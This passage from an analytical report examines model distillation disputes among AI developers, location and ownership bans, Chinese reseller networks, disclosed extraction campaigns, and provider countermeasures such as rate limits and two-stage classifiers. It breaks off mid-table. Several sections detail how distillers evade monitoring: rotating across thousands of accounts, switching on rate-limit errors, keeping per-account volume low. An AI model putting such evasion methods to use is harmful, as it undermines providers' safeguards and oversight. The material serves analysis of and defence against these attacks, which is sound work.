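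### Anthropic and OpenAI

On 1 August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, which an Anthropic spokesman called "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, *Claude API Controversy*, 2025). According to a WIRED report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

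OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is industry standard and that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Crouse took this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would qualify.

Anthropic's public complaint was about building a competing product, which its terms forbid whether or not the customer trains on Claude's answers. Comparing two models can help a rival without distillation. If Claude repairs a program that GPT-5 can't, for example, OpenAI's engineers learn what to work on. The timing also suggests that distillation wasn't the main concern, because OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and a cutoff six days earlier could hardly have changed how it was trained. Anthropic may have been right about the breach, but what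 it has made public fits a dispute between competitors better than a case of distillation.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is another coding tool with a choice of models. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service". It cited Twitter's breach of a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI's violation was distillation.

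The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed and kept its existing models running in the meantime, but refused to provide new ones.

The shutoff never took place. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting another deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI said the deal includes stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but Clubic found almost no detail about them. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan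 to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

Distillation is a more credible motive here than in either of Anthropic's cases. SpaceX trains competing models, its AI division had distilled OpenAI's models before, and the new agreement covers outputs. But eleven weeks' notice would have been a poor defence if SpaceX had wanted to save the answers, because a busy coding tool can collect many in that time. Refusing to supply new models was more protective, and should have kept Astra out of Cursor's standard service for about three months.

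Commercial motives probably mattered too. Clubic relays TechCrunch's suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it data-centre capacity. Neither is confirmed. OpenAI and Musk had also just fought a lawsuit. The cancellation notice seems to have been most useful as a bargaining tool, since OpenAI ended up with the customer and tighter terms.

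Anthropic responded to the same takeover by supporting Cursor. Its co-founder Tom Brown said it would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor, Engadget reports. A year earlier, Anthropic had refused to supply Claude to a coding tool that a rival might buy. Anthropic is a customer of SpaceX's data centres, paying $1.25 billion a month according to Clubic, and that relationship may explain the different response better than any change in the risk of distillation.

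### Distillation among American developers

Musk's admission about xAI is the clearest evidence that American developers distill each other's models. He made it in federal court in spring 2026, under cross-examination in his case against OpenAI, and said the practice was standard among AI companies. His testimony about xAI is credible because it hurt his own side, but his claim about other companies is weaker evidence because it made xAI's conduct look normal. The testimony doesn't show how much distillation improved xAI's models. OpenAI says xAI's own terms are similar to the ones xAI broke.

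American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5 for its Inkling model, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, couldn't have stopped this by closing an account because Kimi K2.5 is open-weight. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. If that is true, Inkling may have learned something from Claude through Kimi, even if Thinking Machines never queried Claude for that purpose. Revoking a developer's access can't prevent this kind of second-hand distillation.

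### What a closed account withholds

A rival that loses its account can no longer send large numbers of requests under its own name, and it loses any special capacity or early access it had negotiated. Revocation matters most for an American company, because it would risk a computer-access claim if it came back under a false name, and an American court could order it to hand over its records. A developer in China that already uses false names would lose much less.

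The three cases also show how much access a company can keep after a provider cuts it off. Windsurf quickly found other suppliers of the Claude 3.x models, but not of the newer Claude 4 models, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Programmers using Cursor could have reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. A provider can ask its cloud partners to refuse a rival, but the rival can still buy through an affiliate or a transfer station that the partner doesn't recognise.

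Users of both Windsurf and Cursor could also enter API keys from their own accounts with the model's provider. They then pay the provider directly, but the tool's owner may still see their requests. If a programmer in Toronto enters her own OpenAI key in Cursor and asks for a change to a payroll program, Cursor can still see the answer if it sends the request through its own servers, and only its privacy promises prevent it from saving that answer. A provider mainly worried about distillation would have blocked this kind of access first. Allowing it makes more sense if the aim is to put pressure on the tool's owner without punishing programmers.

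The rival's employees can also use the model through personal accounts or other companies' products. That may be enough to compare two models on a few hundred tasks, but it is a slow way to gather millions of exchanges. Revocation therefore limits the scale of distillation more than it stops the rival from studying the model. It is most effective with a newly released model, which few other suppliers offer and whose answers the rival hasn't already saved.

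Losing access also sets a rival back more the further behind it is. OpenAI was already among the leaders in August 2025, so it had less to learn from Claude than a weaker developer would, except perhaps in coding, where The Decoder judged Claude Code to be ahead.

### What the provider gives up

A provider can lose little revenue by closing an account. Windsurf's annual recurring revenue was $82 million when Cognition bought it, and only part of that can have gone to Anthropic. If Anthropic was as short of computing power as Kaplan said, it could sell the freed capacity to someone else. OpenAI had more to lose with Cursor. Its models served only about 5% of the tool's traffic, but Cursor gave OpenAI a way to reach programmers who might otherwise choose Claude.

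A customer that loses access to one model can switch to another. When Anthropic restricted its access to Claude, Windsurf cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. It saw no significant drop in usage during the restriction, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), although restoring Claude was its users' most frequent request. Windsurf had an interest in saying that usage held up, but if the claim is true, the restriction put little pressure on the company and moved some of its users to Google's model.

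The damage to trust may last longer than the cutoff. International Business Times reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding tools, so any customer that succeeds in that market may become a competitor, and a takeover rumour alone can put its access at risk. A sensible customer would support several models and negotiate a long notice period. Cursor's contract gave it eleven weeks' notice, while Windsurf got less than a week. A customer might also train its own model to depend less on its suppliers, which would create the kind of competitor that providers want to avoid.

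Revocation can also reduce outside testing. Rival developers have the expertise to find dangerous behaviour in each other's models, and more reason than the provider to publicise it. Later in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models earlier that summer, with some safeguards relaxed. Competitors can therefore do this work by agreement, but if testing requires the provider's permission, the provider can refuse a tester whose findings it expects to dislike.

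An exception for safety evaluation is hard to police because testing and distillation can both begin with a script that sends thousands of prompts and saves the answers. A provider could cap the number of exchanges. A safety test with 2,000 prompts, each repeated five times, needs 10,000 exchanges, far fewer than the millions in the campaigns Anthropic has described. But the Shanghai researchers mentioned earlier fine-tuned a model on 10,750 examples, so a cap that leaves room for serious testing would still allow some distillation. The provider could reduce that risk by choosing the prompts jointly with the tester, but it would then know the test in advance.

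## Bans on Chinese-controlled customers and the resellers that get around them

A provider can close a rival's accounts only if it knows which ones they are. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse whole groups of customers without accusing any of them of distillation. OpenAI blocks API requests from China and other countries where it doesn't offer its services. Anthropic does the same, and since September 2025 it has also turned away Chinese-controlled companies in other countries. These bans stop businesses that are honest about where they are and who owns them. But the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude mostly went through resellers, which also serve many programmers who just want to use Claude.

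### Bans by location

OpenAI had never offered its API in China, but many Chinese developers used it anyway. In June 2024 it emailed them to say that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. A provider can estimate where a request comes from using its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and compare that location with the details the customer gave at sign-up. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports in an article on the resale of Claude for the newsletter ChinaTalk that Anthropic requires a phone number, a payment card from outside China and a matching billing address (Qian, 2026).

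A location test doesn't stop a Chinese company's office in Singapore, because Singapore is a supported country. It also misses some people in China who make their traffic appear to come from elsewhere. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* explains that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account if they have a virtual private network, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Anthropic is stricter, and users who took the same precautions often complain on Chinese social media that it suspended them without warning.

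Google also limits its Gemini API to listed locations, which exclude mainland China. Cloud platforms complicate such bans because they sell other companies' models to their own customers. When OpenAI announced its block in 2024, Microsoft said eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Amazon applies Anthropic's list of supported countries to Claude on Bedrock, but a customer with a false identity can open a cloud account too. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that reseller networks were spreading their requests across its own API and third-party cloud platforms so they could keep operating if one company improved its checks.

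The bans also leave the Chinese market to Chinese developers. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, says the absence of ChatGPT and other American products spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu. But it is illegal in China to offer an AI service without a filing and a security assessment, so American companies might have sold little there anyway.

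### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to the foreign offices of Chinese-controlled companies. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) covers organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever they operate. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had already blocked access by location, so the new part was the ownership test.

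The rule covers control in general, and the 50% ownership threshold is one example of it. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the two stakes gives 42%, which is below the threshold. But the Shenzhen company can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can in turn outvote the German firm's other shareholders. Anthropic didn't specify how it would count indirect stakes, but the rule's general wording on control should cover the German firm either way.

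The location of the parent's headquarters matters more than the nationality of its shareholders. Alibaba is a Cayman Islands company whose shares trade in New York, but it runs its business from Hangzhou, so the rule covers its foreign subsidiaries. A Singapore start-up owned personally by its Chinese founders falls outside the 50% example, because no Chinese company holds the shares. Anthropic could still refuse the start-up if it believed someone in China controlled the company.

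Anthropic's rule covers many companies that have no interest in building language models. As worded, it bars Volvo Cars in Sweden from buying Claude, because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of the company. A rule meant only to prevent distillation could have been limited to companies that train AI models. Anthropic justified the rule mainly on security grounds, arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries are. It mentioned distillation as a further risk.

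Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership, though its terms let it ask customers for information verifying their identity. Public registers in many countries list a company's direct shareholders, but tracing the owners behind them takes work that a provider is unlikely to do for every small API account. A shell company can also hide the connection. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used one with no obvious links to its parent. The rule is therefore most effective against a subsidiary that signs contracts in its own name and has a reputation or a licence to lose.

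An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". A loss of $200 million a year would have been about 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was then about $5 billion. The company could afford the loss more easily than a provider with slower growth or more Chinese-owned customers.

### How transfer stations work

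The resellers known as transfer stations use accounts that appear to be in supported countries, and their customers pay in yuan through Chinese payment apps. Legitimate businesses such as OpenRouter also pass requests to many companies' models, but under agreements with the providers. Transfer stations exist to avoid the providers' restrictions, yet they advertise openly on Chinese shopping sites and social media.

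Qian describes a supply chain in which most participants do only one or two jobs. Some sell accounts in bulk, or the phone numbers and payment cards needed to open them. The transfer station buys these, keeps the service running and replaces accounts as they fail. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals.

Resellers often charge only 10% to 30% of Anthropic's price. They keep their costs down by exploiting free credits and educational discounts, and by splitting one flat-rate subscription among many users. Some of the accounts are paid for with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Anthropic may therefore recover little of the revenue it gave up by banning Chinese customers, even when they keep using Claude. A company that distills Claude also benefits from the discount, because the same budget buys several times as many exchanges.

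But buyers may not get the model they paid for. A reseller can send a request for the most expensive Claude model to a cheaper one, or to a Chinese model, and relabel the answer. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 of these services and found such swaps were widespread. On a medical test, one service's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37%, while Google's official API scored almost 84%. A casual user may notice only that difficult tasks go badly, but a developer that trains on thousands of such answers risks teaching its model a weaker model's mistakes. The developer therefore has to test what it buys or find a supplier it can trust.

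### Why closing one account changes little

Anthropic reported in February that a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. At this scale, closing one account has little effect. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June 2026, almost 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, or about 1,150 per account and 26 per account per day. If Anthropic had closed an average account on the first day, the campaign would have lost about 0.004% of its data.

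Closing thousands of accounts at once disrupts a distiller more, but the distiller may recover quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes banning a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, after which Alibaba soon moved its requests to a second pool. Qian attributes this resilience to the division of labour. When a provider shuts down one reseller, the account merchants and customers remain, and someone else can connect them within hours.

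The Chinese government could do more to stop this trade, because a transfer station that hasn't registered as an AI service breaks Chinese rules. But Qian finds that the authorities are not especially motivated to keep Chinese developers away from American models. Small resellers generally go unpunished, while larger ones are more likely to be punished. This favours a market with many small sellers, which is the hardest kind for Anthropic to police.

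### Most customers are probably not distilling

In April 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" for distillation. Qian argues that the memo and Anthropic's February announcement misread the market by presenting resellers as a way for Chinese labs to distill American models. She found a much larger group of customers, including students, professors, hobbyists, programmers, and companies that use Claude in their ordinary work. Her account implies that most of these customers aren't distilling models.

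Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, similarly describes customers who want cheap tokens and a way around location bans, and who collect data for distillation only "in some cases". The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, also says in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that using a transfer station doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

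Qian could be right about the resellers' customers even if distillation makes up much of the traffic, because a small share of customers could account for a large share of the exchanges. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Matching that would take about 60,000 ordinary programmers if each sent Claude 50 requests a day. Nobody has published a breakdown of the resellers' traffic.

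If Anthropic bans only the accounts that seem to be used for distillation, the reseller network keeps running. Banning the whole network to stop one distiller also cuts off thousands of people who broke Anthropic's location rule but didn't collect outputs to train a model.

### The trade in users' conversations

Programmers who aren't distilling may still supply a rival with training data, because every request and answer passes through the reseller's server, and the reseller can keep copies. Suppose a programmer in Hangzhou uses a transfer station to have Claude fix a program that calculates shipping costs. She rejects the first attempt, runs the second and tells Claude that it works. The saved log contains a real task, a failed solution, a successful one and a human judgement of both. A company can train on this log without sending Claude any requests itself. Anthropic has little chance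 of noticing, because the programmer's requests are ordinary work.

When Qian wrote in May 2026, several Chinese developers had claimed that resellers made their real profit from these logs and used low prices to attract customers. She considered the systematic sale of logs unverified. Collections of Claude's reasoning were circulating on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, but their origin was unclear.

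Four months later, Anthropic stated as fact that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which recorded and sold the conversations. Anthropic didn't name the vendors or say how many conversations SenseTime bought, so its report shows that a market exists but not how large it is.

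MiniMax allegedly ran its own transfer station through the shell company mentioned earlier. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. An ordinary reseller might have offered the same selection, since people in China don't need a transfer station to reach Chinese models. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, although a Chinese company reselling Claude for profit would also have had a reason to hide it.

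Three developers went further, according to Anthropic, and used conversations with their own customers:

- Moonshot sent customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers as if they came from Kimi. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is fewer than six requests per account per day.
- DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who were using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code.
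- Xiaomi, better known for its phones, answered customers with its own model but saved the conversations and replayed them through Claude. Most of this began as a free trial of its model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi had offered the trial to attract foreign developers for this purpose.

Some of these customers, who had chosen a Chinese model, would have been alarmed to learn that their data went to an American company. According to Anthropic, a user it believes is linked to China's army gave Kimi footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person being tracked was behaving abnormally. Another was working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry, and DeepSeek's relay exposed live credentials for a government database. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers where their data went, and thinks DeepSeek's customers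 were probably unaware.

### The disclosed campaigns

In a memo on 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers, TechInformed reported. Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February. It presented the June figures in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Standard. The September figures cover five companies.

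| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Not given | Request metadata led to individual researchers |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the same total | Not given | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the same total | Not given | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |
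| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June | A spokesperson gave no details |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | May to July | "High confidence"; no specific evidence |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | May to July | Same |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 14 days in July | Same |
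| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation | 17 days in June and July | Same |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April | Same |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges. Adding the June figure would double-count Alibaba's exchanges from May and early June. The figures also cover periods of different lengths, so the totals are a poor guide to which company was most active. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over its 14 days, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months.

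DeepSeek's total was some 80 times what Anthropic had reported in February. Its activity may have grown that much, but Anthropic had also improved its detection since then and may have found exchanges it would previously have missed. Alibaba's account numbers are also hard to reconcile. If almost 25,000 accounts took part by early June and one of its two main pools held fewer than 5,000, most of the others should have been in the second pool, whose size Anthropic didn't give.

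These figures measure traffic, and only some of it became training data. Zhipu, which sells its models abroad under the name Z.ai, used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up material Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot saved at least some of the answers it relayed to customers. One coding task can take dozens of exchanges, so 151 million exchanges might contain only a few million finished examples. That would still be a very large collection. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can significantly improve coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

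### How strong the attributions are

Anthropic explained its reasoning most fully in February. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. Few ordinary customers would move that much traffic so quickly, so the shift is good evidence of an organised effort. The link to MiniMax depends on the metadata and infrastructure evidence, which Anthropic hasn't published.

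Anthropic gave less explanation for the June accusation, and its spokesperson declined to go into detail, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

In September, Anthropic described the companies' methods at length but didn't explain how it had connected each set of accounts to its owner. Some details, such as how DeepSeek's software chose which customers' requests to relay, are hard to infer from request patterns alone. DeepSeek's engineers may have asked Claude to help write that software. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and that Alibaba used it to develop internal infrastructure for building models. If DeepSeek did the same, Anthropic would have seen the plan in DeepSeek's own requests, and the attribution would be stronger than the published evidence suggests.

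Shared resellers also make it harder to count each company's exchanges. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well, so Anthropic had to separate each company's exchanges from the others' and from those of unrelated customers. It could have overcounted a company's exchanges if it assigned whole accounts to that company, and it probably missed some if it counted only requests that matched a known pattern. Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell whether it did either.

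No outsider has checked the totals, and SCSP labels the February and June figures as allegations from the provider. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting large numbers, since its June letter asked Congress to penalise the Chinese labs and close loopholes that give them access to advanced chips. OpenAI's memo supports the accusation against DeepSeek because it concerns a different company's models, but OpenAI competes with the same Chinese developers. The detail and the number of separate cases make it reasonable to believe that large campaigns took place, though each company's share is much less certain.

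The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed covered the announcement. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June, or to *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". His response addresses distillation in general but not the false accounts. Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

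The Chinese government has taken a similar position. In September, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington called the American accusations unfounded and politically motivated, according to ПРАЙМ's *Anthropic уличила китайских конкурентов в скрытом использовании Claude* (2026). The government may have been more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but told their American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

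### What Chinese documents show

The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in November 2026, provides evidence independent of the American providers' claims. Many of the documents are papers and patents in which Chinese researchers describe their own methods. Alibaba researchers, for example, reported in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, then using the plans to help train a smaller model. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times.

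Reuters also found specialist workers who prepared the training material and companies that had built software to automate the process. This suggests that distillation from American models had become routine in parts of Chinese industry, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures. The published cases involve OpenAI's models, and the only one whose size Reuters gave, the Shanghai project with 10,750 examples, is far smaller than the campaigns in the table. Researchers who publish their methods also differ from a company that hides behind thousands of false accounts.

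OpenAI's location ban did not keep the outputs of either o1 or GPT-4o mini out of the Shanghai project's training set. OpenAI released both models after it began blocking Chinese traffic in July 2024, and the project's paper appeared within five months of the block's start. The researchers might have obtained the outputs through Microsoft's cloud, a colleague abroad or a public dataset, so the project doesn't prove that anyone evaded the block.

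Official policy in China also encourages distillation, though it doesn't direct companies to distill American models. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make models cheaper to run. Companies can follow it by using an open-weight Chinese model as the teacher. Some developers are apparently unsure what they are allowed to do with foreign models. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had asked China's industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

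## Usage limits, identity checks and monitoring

A distiller with a foreign phone number and payment card can pass location and ownership checks, so the provider has to judge the account by how it is used. The provider can cap how much any account sends, demand proof of who opened it, and search its own records for signs of organised collection. These measures are fairly easy to apply when the distiller has one account, but much harder when it has thousands.

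### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens that one account can send in a minute, a day or a month. After that, the server rejects further requests with error 429, "too many requests", until the period ends. Delay matters to a distiller because competition may force it to collect its data and finish training quickly (*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, 2026). At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need almost 79 years to make the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June 2026.

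That campaign took 45 days because its roughly 25,000 accounts averaged only 26 exchanges a day each, which a programmer can send in a morning. If the accounts shared the work evenly, a daily cap of 26 or more exchanges per account would not have slowed the campaign. A cap of 13 would have halved its pace, but would have made Claude useless for most programming. Under a cap of 1,000, Alibaba would have needed only 640 accounts to keep the same pace. A rate limit therefore determines how many accounts a distiller has to buy, and merchants sell accounts in bulk.

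Software automates switching between accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes several common designs. One stays on an account until the server returns a 429 ("Too Many Requests") error, then moves to the next. Ordinary programmers also ask for this feature, because it keeps their programs from stalling.

### From a single request to a closed account

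A few requests look suspicious by themselves, such as those that ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that flags such requests, to find them. Most requests in a distillation campaign are harder to recognise. Anthropic published an example, modelled on prompts it had seen, that tells Claude it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights "grounded in real data and supported by complete and transparent reasoning". A consultant could send the same prompt, but Anthropic says variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. That pattern would fit someone building a training set, who needs the same kind of answer to thousands of different problems.

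A provider can next look at everything one account has sent. High volume exposes some campaigns. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, estimates that Alibaba's larger summer campaign averaged several hundred exchanges per account per day, based on about 3,500 accounts. If the nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic banned are additional to those, the average is closer to 200. Moonshot's relay, at fewer than six exchanges per account per day, would not stand out.

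In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a list of warning signs, which Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) both summarise. Every sign on it can also have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
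|---|---|
| Use around the clock, without idle periods | A company runs an automated agent overnight |
| A new subscription reaches its maximum almost at once | A programmer has switched from another provider |
| An individual subscription with the traffic of a large business | A start-up has put off buying a business plan |
| Unusually heavy subscription use compared with API use | The flat-rate plan is cheaper |
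| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | The user is travelling or has a new computer |
| Thousands or even millions of queries on one topic | A researcher is running a benchmark |
| Accounts with similar registration and payment details | An employer pays for its staff |
| Coordinated activity across accounts | A company divides one job among several keys |

The last two signs helped Anthropic connect DeepSeek's accounts, and a provider can see them only by comparing accounts. According to Khilar, Anthropic linked the accounts in Alibaba's summer campaign because they all used the same fixed prompt.

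Request timing can reveal that accounts are connected even when their prompts and payment details differ. For example, a distiller might run eight copies of a program across 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the full answer, and then moves to the next account on a shared list. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and they tend to be neighbours on the list. The number of busy accounts stays unusually steady, whereas among 40 unrelated customers it would rise and fall at random. A provider can measure this by recording when each request arrives and when its answer finishes.

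The provider must then decide how to act on these signals. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier against distillation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of two stages in another Anthropic safety system. A first classifier that uses little compute scans all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. Because the first stage doesn't refuse any requests, more false alarms are acceptable there. If it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary requests and the second stage wrongly confirms 2% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.1%.

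Anthropic can respond by blocking a request, capping the account's usage or closing it. It also charges for blocked queries. According to a statement that Khilar quotes, the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, "often in less than two hours" after they joined a campaign. That figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught. A drawback of fast bans is that the distiller learns which accounts the provider has recognised. In February, Anthropic learned how quickly MiniMax could redirect its traffic only because it was still watching the campaign.

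### How many legitimate customers a classifier flags

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes if distillers are rare. Take a provider with a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers, and a classifier that flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 0.1% of everyone else's. It flags 4,500 distillers' accounts and 995 legitimate ones, so 18% of the flagged accounts are innocent. In general, if $p$ is the share of accounts that belong to distillers, $d$ the share of those that the classifier flags, and $f$ the false-positive rate, the innocent share of flagged accounts is

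$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+dp}$$

The result changes a great deal with $p$ and $f$:

| Distillers' accounts per million | False-positive rate | Distillers' accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Innocent share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 69% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 450 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 96% |

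If the provider closes flagged accounts automatically, it cuts off about 1,000 innocent customers even in the best case. Staff could check each account first, but at ten minutes per account, one person would need about 23 working weeks to check the 5,495 accounts in the top row. By then, a distiller would have replaced its accounts several times. A provider that wants to act within two hours has to automate most decisions.

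Anthropic says its system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but no outsider has tested the figure. If the rate applies to accounts, the table's 0.1% rows are a fair guide to the effect on customers. If it applies to requests, a programmer who sends 50 requests a day could expect one or two false alarms a month, and Anthropic would have to require several alarms before closing an account.

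### Detection rates in published tests

Researchers have had good results examining batches of requests instead of single ones. The method in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) converts each request into numbers that represent its meaning, then compares recent traffic with older traffic the provider trusts. It raises an alarm if the two differ by more than trusted traffic normally varies. The paper reports high detection and almost no false alarms across 14 pairings of attack traffic with normal traffic. *The Hydra Account Problem*, published by Didit, a company that sells identity checks, gives the result as 100% detection with 0.3% false positives for traffic only from an attacker.

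This type of detector did much worse when Khilar tried it on real conversations. It caught a campaign of maths problems in 60% of the weeks tested but raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, although Khilar had set it to allow only 1%.

Khilar's own detectors, which looked for groups of accounts whose topics departed from normal traffic in the same direction, did better. The data came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, with scrambled internet addresses standing in for accounts. Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 that were secretly working together and sent a combined total of about 1,640 requests a week, or roughly five per account per day. Khilar then finalized the designs and ran them once on 17 weeks of data not used to develop them. The detectors caught plain campaigns in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. In earlier tests,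 monitors that examined one account at a time had caught almost nothing.

To find out what evasion costs, Khilar trained a small student model on 3,000 examples from each kind of campaign and measured the gain on a maths test:

| Campaign | Weeks in which Khilar's most robust detector caught it | Student's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from a public maths dataset | 100% | 10.4 |
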